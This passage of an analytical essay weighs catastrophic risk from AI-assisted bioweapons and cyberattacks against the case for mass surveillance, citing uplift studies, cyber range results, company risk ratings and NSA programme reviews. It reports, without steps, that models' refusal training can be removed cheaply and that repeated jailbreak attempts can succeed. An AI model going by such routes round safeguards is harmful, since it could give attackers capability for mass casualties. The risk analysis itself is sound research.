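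Other work suggests that the remaining barrier may shrink. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a system that links AI to smart glasses and robots to help people with laboratory work. Such a system might convey some of what participants were looking for on YouTube. It also cites a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey, who report that current models can guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. None of the work surveyed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* demonstrates making a weapon from start to finish.

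A rough calculation suggests that basic laboratory skill has not been the only barrier to a catastrophic attack. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, a rate that would produce about four million graduates in thirty years. If a degree had been enough for an attack, and each graduate had the first section's illustrative 1 in 10 million chance of attempting one in a given year, there would have been an attempt about every two and a half years in the United States alone. Either most graduates lack something else that an attack requires, such as expert judgement, or far fewer of them would ever try. If they lack expert judgement, AI that supplies it would add much more to their capacity for an attack than to a complete beginner's.

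### Experts and the companies' own ratings

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that experts can use AI to work in a neighbouring field where they lack training. A virologist who needs help with data analysis, for example, already knows how to keep cells alive and when to distrust an answer. Most controlled laboratory studies have involved novices, so the evidence about experts comes mainly from planning exercises that AI companies ran on their own models.

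Those exercises show clear progress. In 2024, Anthropic found no significant benefit for 30 experts using Claude 3. An online summary of its April 2026 assessment, *Section 2*, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with different models. Protocols written with the newest model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6, but no one produced a complete protocol.

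The latest results are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to work on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus scenario, 13 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

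Anthropic rates biological and chemical risk on two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company has put its strongest models of 2026 in the first category and has not put any in the second, but it has become less certain:

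- In June, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had access to it without safeguards.
- In September, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".
- In November it decided the same for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have led to a different decision.

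A CB-1 rating means that Anthropic thinks the model's help is substantial enough to require protection, not that a novice using it would succeed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. The ratings describe the model itself, so the danger to the public depends on how well the safeguards work.

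Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, made public in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The same research can often be used to develop either a vaccine or a weapon, so these cases do not establish that anyone intended harm. However, some of the people seeking this kind of help already have laboratories and training.

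### What AI can do to a computer network

Attacking a computer takes no manual skill. An AI system can carry out the whole attack while its user only chooses the target, so there is almost no difference between helping a novice and replacing an expert.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks safely. This one imitated a company's network, and its designers had hardened it and planted no way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

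Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company might notice the intruder and cut it off, and might not have given it that initial access.

Evasion could therefore matter a good deal. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra separately, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged a 100 per cent success rate both at finding and exploiting flaws and at attacking simulated networks. On evasion tasks it scored 52 per cent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, so the two groups evidently tested different kinds of hardening.

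The pace of change is clearer than the absolute level of capability. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to pass a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models were beating a much harder network every time.

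OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both Astra models. A few hundred dollars now buys hacking work that used to need a skilled team, so Hanson's doubt that small groups are becoming more dangerous is hard to maintain for hacking.

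### Why a compromised network is not a catastrophe

Taking over a company's network is usually a long way from causing mass death or the breakdown of a society. The company can disconnect its machines, restore its data from backups and work by hand in the meantime. NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and is often called the most destructive cyberattack so far, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, or about 0.01 per cent of a year's world output. Bostrom's threshold is a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade.

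To get closer to that, an attacker would first have to reach systems that control physical things, such as power stations or water treatment works. Many of these have mechanical protections that software cannot override. The attacker would also have to hit many of them together, since a country can usually send crews and spare parts to a single damaged region. The damage would then have to outlast the repairs, because a day without electricity is an inconvenience for most people, while a year without it across a continent could kill a great many through hunger, disease and the collapse of medical care.

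AI makes the second of these steps cheaper. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand networks like AISI's would cost $168,000. A single flaw in widely used software, like the two that developers repaired in the programming language PHP in October 2026, could also expose many organisations at once. But nobody has demonstrated AI doing lasting physical damage on that scale, and we cannot learn how quickly people would recover from a simulation without defenders. The evidence supports the claim that capacity for serious crime and sabotage is widespread. It supports only concern about mass death or social breakdown, mainly in countries whose power, water and hospitals all depend on the same weak software.

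### How quickly dangerous models reach everyone

As long as a capability exists only in a company's own model, the company can supervise its use, and its safeguards are improving. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, so it matters that OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

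Most of this protection disappears when people can download the model. Only its training to refuse remains, and users can usually remove that with a little more training. Esvelt and others, whose work Nielsen cites, did this for a few hundred dollars. The developer cannot close anybody's account, and cannot recall copies if somebody later discovers that the model is dangerous.

How long the leading capabilities stay under supervision therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make the longer estimate more realistic.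 AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

These gaps are short compared with the time defence takes. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If an open-weight model of similar ability follows four to ten months later, people will be able to download it between January and July 2027. Averages can mislead, since a model may match the leading models in mathematics and still trail them in hacking.

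Hong's biology trial used the leading models of mid-2025 with their filters off. On any of these estimates, open-weight models had caught up with them by about the middle of 2026, so the trial's results are a rough guide to the help that anyone can now get without supervision. That help would not have been enough for most novices.

Developers of open-weight models can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out. This should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the refusal training. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking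 test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

The removal thus cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. It still doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But hacking draws heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The approach might work better in biology, where more depends on specialised facts that ordinary users don't need.

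Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so one of the most careful releases was also the most capable. Other developers do not have to follow Moonshot's example, and an attacker would choose the model that best suited the purpose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how another model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

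### From one attack to a devastated civilisation

An uplift study can measure whether more people could make a dangerous virus, but not what the virus would do to the world. The Spanish flu killed perhaps 50 million people, under 3 per cent of humanity at the time. Somebody who recreated a pandemic that severe could commit one of the worst crimes in history and still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching it in one act would probably take a pathogen worse than any in modern times, or a breakdown of society that greatly added to the deaths.

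CB-2 concerns new weapons, so it is more relevant than CB-1 to the fear of civilisational devastation. But even a model that crossed the CB-2 threshold would only have replaced scarce experts, who would still have needed a workable design for something far deadlier than existing diseases. Whether such a design exists within a small group's reach is a question about biology, and no test of AI has answered it. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 suggest that AI was not close to providing one in November 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because the same model saved far more work than its predecessor.

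Forecasters do not expect risk to rise in proportion to skill either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future version of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Most outbreaks would do far less harm than the catastrophes in Bostrom's argument.

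The need for surveillance depends heavily on which group gains the capacity first. Suppose that 5,000 specialists could each cause a catastrophe and that the chance of an attempt is again 1 in 10 million per person per year. The median survival time would be almost 1,400 years even if the authorities intercepted no attempts, and most of the specialists would work in institutions that already know who they are. If all four million American biology graduates had the same capacity, the authorities would have to intercept about 99.8 per cent of attempts to reach a median of even 1,000 years. The evidence from 2026 is closer to the first case. Specialists can work much faster with AI but have not yet used it to produce a feasible plan for a new weapon.

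## How many people would use such a capacity?

Both calculations assume that a capable person has a 1 in 10 million chance of attempting a catastrophe in any year. Nobody has measured this probability, which is P in the four-factor model. With four million capable graduates and no interception, the median survival time is less than two years if P is 1 in 10 million, but about 170 years if P is 1 in a billion.

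### Sotos's estimate

Sotos, a physician, wanted to know how long technical civilisations last, because the number of them that we could hope to hear from in our galaxy depends on it. His model uses only P and E, the number of capable people, and a civilisation ends with the first attempt. The chance of lasting y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Adding up this chance over all future years gives the average lifetime, L, and it follows that

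L < 1/(E × P)

When P is small, the two sides are almost equal. Civilisations can also die of other causes, which would make L shorter still. Sotos puts E for the Earth at about 2 so far, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival time of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of starting the final war would have to be below about 1 in 2,900.

To see how large E might become, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work indexed under "genetic techniques" and published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 585,000 papers with 1.56 million different author names. Roughly 180,000 of the names appeared on five or more papers. He uses these counts as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit a future genetic technique capable of ending civilisation. He does not claim that such a technique exists, and he notes that far fewer people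 engineer organisms today.

P has no such source. Sotos defines it as the sum of all the reasons why somebody might set off the catastrophe, including greed, hatred, mental illness and incompetence, and then tries different values. These are the median survival times that his formula gives:

| Yearly chance per person (P) | 180,000 capable people | 1.56 million capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 39 years | about 4.5 years |
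| 1 in 100 million | about 390 years | about 45 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3,900 years | about 450 years |

These times shorten if the number of capable people grows. At 2 per cent growth a year, 390 years becomes about 110. Sotos also suggests planning for a much lower risk than one half. He imagines a million people in hospitals around the world writing custom viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk of catastrophe down to 1 per cent over ten years, each person's yearly chance of causing one would have to be below 1 in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature". He adds that nobody knows whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring P to zero.

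An earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos generalises, found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average, but this is probably less hopeful than it sounds. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population, which implies a thousand attacks in the first year. Population growth of 2 per cent a year would balance the attacks only once about 300,000 people remained, so humanity would presumably spend most of the 8,000 years as a small remnant with few attackers.

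Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would make survival times shorter, but this is true only if P differs from person to person, and even then the effect is tiny unless somebody is almost certain to act. Uncertainty about everybody's P at once makes survival times longer. Suppose 100,000 people have the capacity. If P is known to be 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving 200 years is about 14 per cent. If P is equally likely to be 2 in 10 million or zero, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving is about 51 per cent. Short median times calculated from a guessed P therefore overstate how confident anyone should be of disaster.

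### One person in a million

Bostrom bases his figure of more than one undeterrable person in a million on how much people vary. He expects that however immoral or self-defeating an act is, some small fraction of people would choose it. He cites no count to support the figure.

His figure is a share of the population, whereas P is a yearly rate. If one person in a million would act, and each took about ten years to do so, P would be 1 in 10 million. If scientists are as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual, the chance that Sotos's 180,000 regular authors include at least one member is about 16 per cent. For his 1.56 million names it is about 79 per cent. The whole world would contain some 8,300 members.

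Bostrom thinks halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent because he spreads his uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, from a million deaths per attacker to the death of everyone. The same assumption can be used to work out the effect of much larger changes, if everyone in the residual attacks once and succeeds, their death tolls are added together, and devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths.

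| Size of the residual | Attackers worldwide | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 830 | about 96% |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | about 70% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | about 44% |

Halving the residual of would-be destroyers from 8,300 to 4,150 would not change the risk, because about 1,250 attackers would be enough even with the weakest of these weapons. Making it a thousand times smaller would reduce the risk by only a little over half. So if Bostrom's assumption is right, showing that he overestimated the residual tenfold would hardly weaken his case.

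But this assumes each attacker would kill at least a million people. If a new weapon could as easily kill a thousand or ten thousand, the number of attackers matters much more. The calculation also ignores time. Even if a single attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, halving the number of people who would try doubles the average wait for the first attack. A society that expects to have a vaccine in thirty years has good reason to want that delay.

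### Groups that have tried

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of an organisation that wanted mass death and had the means to pursue it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming Armageddon that his followers would survive. According to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

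The sect had also tried to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) traces such difficulties through the accounts of key insiders. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel". Bleek adds that repeated failure did not deter the sect.

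Al-Qaeda set up a laboratory in Afghanistan with the help of a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmed, and a former Malaysian army captain, Yazid Sufaat. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the American government's efforts to find out how far the group had got. He later assembled a timeline, *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, and described the programme as methodical and run from the highest level. According to the Deccan Herald's report on his work, the group had apparently not managed to turn its anthrax into a weapon when the invasion of 2001 forced its scientists to flee.

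These cases show that some people capable of running an organisation have wanted such weapons. If both groups had possessed Bostrom's pathogen and used it, that would be two catastrophes in about thirty years, which implies a median survival time of only ten years. But it is doubtful that both would have used it. An al-Qaeda spokesman claimed in 2002 that the group had the right to kill four million Americans, and the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point quotes an enthusiast who imagined one person scattering anthrax on the White House lawn. Both had a particular enemy in mind. Anthrax suits that purpose far better than a pandemic because it does not spread from person to person, whereas a pandemic would also kill the people al-Qaeda said it was defending.

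Bleek knows of only one other attempt by a non-state actor to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air, the American anthrax letters of 2001. If the FBI was right, the sender was an army scientist with years of experience and the most skilled lone attacker on record. Yet some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

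Governments have gone much further. Esvelt (2026) points out in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that tens of thousands of Soviet researchers worked on biological weapons. Their programme produced a weaponised strain of smallpox, even though using it in war would probably have harmed the Soviet population too. These researchers were competent professionals, and few of them can have been nihilists. Their example shows that many ordinary scientists will build such weapons if a state asks them to and tells them it is for their country's defence. It is much weaker evidence that they would release one on their own initiative. Surveillance of private citizens would not have stopped the state that employed them.

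### Lone killers and survey answers

Very few people are known to have wanted to kill most of humanity. In the early 1970s two college students in Chicago, Allen Schwander and Stephen Pera, planned to do it with bacteria and repopulate the world with a small chosen group. They scaled the plan down to poisoning the city's water before alarmed recruits reported them. In May 2025 a man who objected to human life on principle bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomb killed him and injured several others.

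A list of such cases gives a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who kept quiet, and people who have no way to end the world have little reason to say they want to. The list may also include people who would have changed their minds if they had been able to act.

The rate of attacks by killers who expect to die is a better guide to how often people would act. In the United States, where guns are easy to get, about half a dozen public shootings a year kill four or more people, and many of the gunmen die as well. The country has roughly 265 million adults, so that is about one attack per 44 million adults per year. Airline pilots are a more worrying comparison, since each can kill a hundred or more people within minutes. Investigators have blamed or suspected a pilot's deliberate act in roughly half a dozen airliner crashes since the early 1980s, though other experts dispute some of these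 findings. If there were an average of 200,000 airline pilots over that time, the rate is about one such crash per million pilots per year, even though airlines check their pilots' health and background.

If Sotos's 180,000 authors could end civilisation and were as likely to do it as a pilot is to crash a plane deliberately, civilisation's median survival time would be about four years. At the gunmen's rate, it would be about 170 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows how steeply willingness falls as the number of victims rises. The pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, and the passengers happened to be on board. A person who would kill 150 strangers might still be unwilling to kill a billion people, including everyone they love.

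The gap between the two rates may reflect how much preparation each act takes. Crashing a plane takes a pilot almost none, while a gunman has to obtain a weapon and plan an attack. Growing a virus would take weeks, giving most people time to lose their nerve or recover from a crisis. If a technology reduced those weeks to an afternoon, P might rise along with E. The comparison is rough, since pilots and gunmen differ in many other ways.

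Surveys produce far higher numbers. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study what they call the "need for chaos" by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". In an early American survey, about a quarter of respondents agreed. The same share of all American adults would be more than 60 million people, nearly all of whom live ordinary lives. The researchers found that people with high scores were more willing to share hostile political rumours, which takes no real effort.

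A survey could hardly measure the apocalyptic residual. If one person in a million belongs to it, a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none. If 1 per cent of respondents tick boxes carelessly or as a joke, they will outnumber the real members by ten thousand to one. Surveys can show that destructive fantasies are common, so there is probably a large pool of angry people who could join the residual. Repression may add to that pool, as Ćirković fears.

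### Whether malice and competence go together

Sceptics distinguish people who use destruction as a means from people who want it for its own sake. Most terrorists are in the first group. They want territory, revenge or a change of policy, which they could not get by destroying the world, and governments can sometimes bargain with them or deter them. Governments cannot bargain with cults that want to end the world, but these cults are much rarer and tend to have fewer contacts and less skill.

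The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, cities would suffer bombings and sabotage every day. He reasons that only a fraction of the few who are eager would have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen. In an article co-written with Rees, he also notes that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complex plots.

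The record is consistent with the view that few people would use such a capacity. People have been able to do terrible things with poison, fire or a lorry for decades, and they rarely do. But there are several possible reasons for this. Mass destruction may be harder than it looks, or the people who want it may be unusually incompetent. The police may also already stop many plots, in which case attacks are rare partly because of the surveillance that sceptics of Bostrom would like to limit.

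The sceptics' estimate also depends on conditions staying the same, whereas Bostrom expects a first attack to inspire imitators. Aircraft hijacking spread this way. After a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971, about fifteen others tried something similar in 1972. Hijackings in the United States fell sharply after airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, so checks at airports alone were enough to end this wave of imitation.

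Imitation matters most for weapons of moderate power. If the first bomb destroys one city, a tenfold rise in P afterwards could lead to enough further attacks to end urban life. Imitation matters less for a pathogen that kills billions on its first use, because the damage is done before anybody can copy the attack.

The other reply to the sceptics is that many people who want to cause mass death may lack the skill. Suppose one person in a million wants to do it and only one in a thousand of those has the ability. The world would then have about eight people with both. A tool that supplied the ability would raise the number to 8,300, even if nobody became more malicious. Amodei worries that AI could be such a tool. A long record of incompetent attackers is a poor guide to a world where competence is easy to acquire. AI might also reduce the need for accomplices, such as the recruits who gave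 away the Chicago students, although the company running the system might notice the plot instead.

Still, Pinker's list includes discipline as well as knowledge, and software is better at supplying knowledge. An attacker has to keep working through failures for months without giving up or boasting about the work. Aum remains the most disturbing case because it had that persistence, even though its biological weapons did not work.

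### The Rees–Pinker wager

Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He had in mind "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses, as well as organised terrorists. Pinker bet against the prediction in 2017, for a stake of $400 that would go to charity. Rees (2021) says in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, which the two wrote together, that he fervently hoped to lose.

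Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties, but a natural pandemic would not count, so the result of the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men nevertheless agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this criterion from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) had conceded beforehand that winning would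 not settle the scientific question. He believed that he had probably been wrong about what had happened. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak.

The wager is weak evidence of how many people would use a catastrophic capacity, whichever way one reads it. Rees had been writing about the danger since 2002, and even if the true chance of such an event had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in the eighteen years to the end of 2020 would have been about 40 per cent. If the virus did come from a laboratory, it supports his warning about error but is not evidence about malice. None of the laboratory's staff in Wuhan would have belonged to the apocalyptic residual, so monitoring them for murderous intent would have found none.

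## Can surveillance find rare attackers in time?

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate search would turn up mostly innocent people. This limits how far surveillance can raise q, the share of attempts that somebody intercepts. Even a correct alarm won't stop an attack if it comes too late or nobody acts on it.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 100 of the roughly 330 million people in the United States are planning a catastrophic attack. A detector flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Then

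true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 329,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000

Only about one in 3,300 of the people flagged is a plotter, even though the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of the population correctly. Innocent people so outnumber plotters that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept imprisoning about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even by that standard, a detector searching a country for 100 plotters could flag at most 9,900 innocent people, a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000. If there were only one plotter, the rate would have to be about 3 in 10 million. The fewer people who would use a catastrophic capacity, the more false alarms we should expect for each real plotter.

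The harm from false alarms depends on how the authorities respond to them. Discreetly checking each of the 330,000 people for ten hours would occupy about 1,900 investigators for a year, which a large country could manage. Arresting them all would itself be a catastrophe, because nearly all of them would be innocent.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system assesses each person. A system like the High-tech Panopticon monitors people continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people every day instead of every year, it would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of the population at least once within a year.

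### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to check flagged people again by a different method. Suppose the second check correctly flags 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people. If the two checks' errors are independent and the authorities act only on people flagged by both, the number of innocent people affected falls from 330,000 to 3,300, but ten more plotters escape.

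| Arrangement | Plotters found, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 99 | 330,000 | about 3,300 |
| Both checks must agree, independent errors | 89 | 3,300 | about 37 |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 89 | 66,000 | about 740 |
| Either check is enough, independent errors | 99.9 | 3.6 million | about 36,000 |

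The third row is probably more realistic than the second. A virologist who reads about dangerous viruses and orders laboratory supplies may look suspicious both to software that reads messages and to an officer who looks at purchases, because the same job explains both signs. An officer who already knows that the software has raised an alarm is not an independent check either.

Shared errors also make plotters harder to catch. If the most careful plotters escape both checks, accepting an alarm from either one catches hardly any more of them than the first check alone. This is a serious problem for the case for comprehensive surveillance, because with ten million capable people, the authorities would have to intercept about 99.93 per cent of attempts. Requiring both checks to agree would lower the share they intercept, while accepting an alarm from either would produce a very large number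 of false alarms.

### What bulk phone records achieved

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. President Obama defended the NSA's programmes by saying they had averted at least 50 threats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, examined the evidence for the phone programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

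The NSA stored the numbers, times and lengths of calls for five years, but not what people said. An analyst could search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reason to link to terrorism. The analyst could then trace contacts up to three steps away from that number. If each number had 100 contacts, one search could reach a million numbers.

Intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 successes, of which 12 involved the phone records. The board sorted the 12 by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once:

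| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
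| Directly helped to disrupt an attack | 0 |

The one new suspect had sent money to a terrorist group abroad and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In nearly all of the seven cases where the records added or confirmed details, they only repeated what the FBI had learned by other means.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with the phone companies until a court approved a search. Even so, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the government had used 14 court orders to collect 434 million records about more than 19 million phone numbers. Setzer (2020) reports in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the new programme led to one significant investigation in four years. Of 15 intelligence reports that drew on it, only two gave the FBI information it had not received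 from other sources.

This record counts against keeping data on everyone in case it becomes useful. It is weaker evidence about software that searches a whole population for suspicious behaviour, because the phone searches always began with someone already under suspicion.

### Targeted surveillance did better

The same board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reached a very different conclusion about Section 702. Under this law, the NSA reads the emails and listens to the calls of particular foreigners abroad. Analysts had to pick each target individually. In 2013 there were 89,138 targets, and the agency also collected messages that Americans exchanged with them. Of the cases the board reviewed in 2014, about 30 began with information from Section 702, and about 20 others were existing investigations that the information supported. Together these cases led to well over a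 hundred arrests.

In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking about the right mix of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. He and his accomplices had planned to set off bombs on the subway within the week.

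The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes more recent successes. In one case, foreign police arrested people plotting an attack, inspired by Islamic State, on a concert in Europe. The board's staff concluded that the United States is safer with the programme, but the board had too few members to vote on the report, and the intelligence agencies supplied many of the examples. Harper (2007), then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate that secrecy makes it hard to judge whether programmes of this general kind work.

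Researchers at a Washington think tank tried to get round the secrecy by using court records and news reports. For New America's *Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, they studied 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda whom American authorities had charged with terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They asked how each investigation had begun:

- Bulk phone records had started at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four people.
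- Section 702 had played a role in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified legal authority in another 1.3 per cent.
- Informants, tips from local communities and other traditional methods had started most of the cases.
- The starting point was unclear for 28 per cent.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, objected that American trials were the wrong place to look for the NSA's successes. The NSA mostly watches foreigners, and its best work might stop a plot abroad without leading to an American trial. When it does help with a trial, prosecutors usually conceal its part. Wittes also pointed out that information can be crucial after a case has begun, and that 24 of the 105 incidents took place before 2006, when the phone programme gained its legal basis under Section 215.

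He is largely right about Section 702. About 40 of the cases the board reviewed involved only people and plots in foreign countries, so a list of American defendants would miss them. His objections are a weaker defence of the phone records collection, because the board saw classified evidence, considered contributions at every stage of an investigation, and started from successes the agencies had chosen.

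### Searching everyone for a pattern

Comprehensive surveillance would have to find people whom nobody yet suspects. The nearest thing to this in the older debate is predictive data mining. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) defines it as searching data for unknown patterns and using them to predict what will happen. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM. He and Harper argued mainly from the September 11 attacks and did not run an experiment.

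Investigators could have found the hijackers, who had left plenty of traces, by starting from known suspects. Two men whom American officials already knew to be in the country had lived together in San Diego. Others had shared a flat, a rented postbox, credit card numbers and frequent-flyer numbers, according to the account of the paper in Technology Liberation Front's *Finding Suspects Isn’t the Problem* (2006). Jonas and Harper therefore wanted agencies to get better at gathering information about particular suspects, because they thought searching the whole population would waste money and investigators' time.

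A committee of the US National Research Council later agreed, calling the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted by Smart Data Collective). According to Reason (2009), the committee objected to scanning the general population but not to mining data about particular suspects.

Taipale (2007) disagreed, arguing before the Senate that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that tamper-proof records of who uses them can make oversight possible. The tools of the time also had little to learn from, a weakness such records could not fix. A bank can train software to recognise fraud from many thousands of past frauds, but there have been few large terrorist attacks, and their planners worked in different ways.

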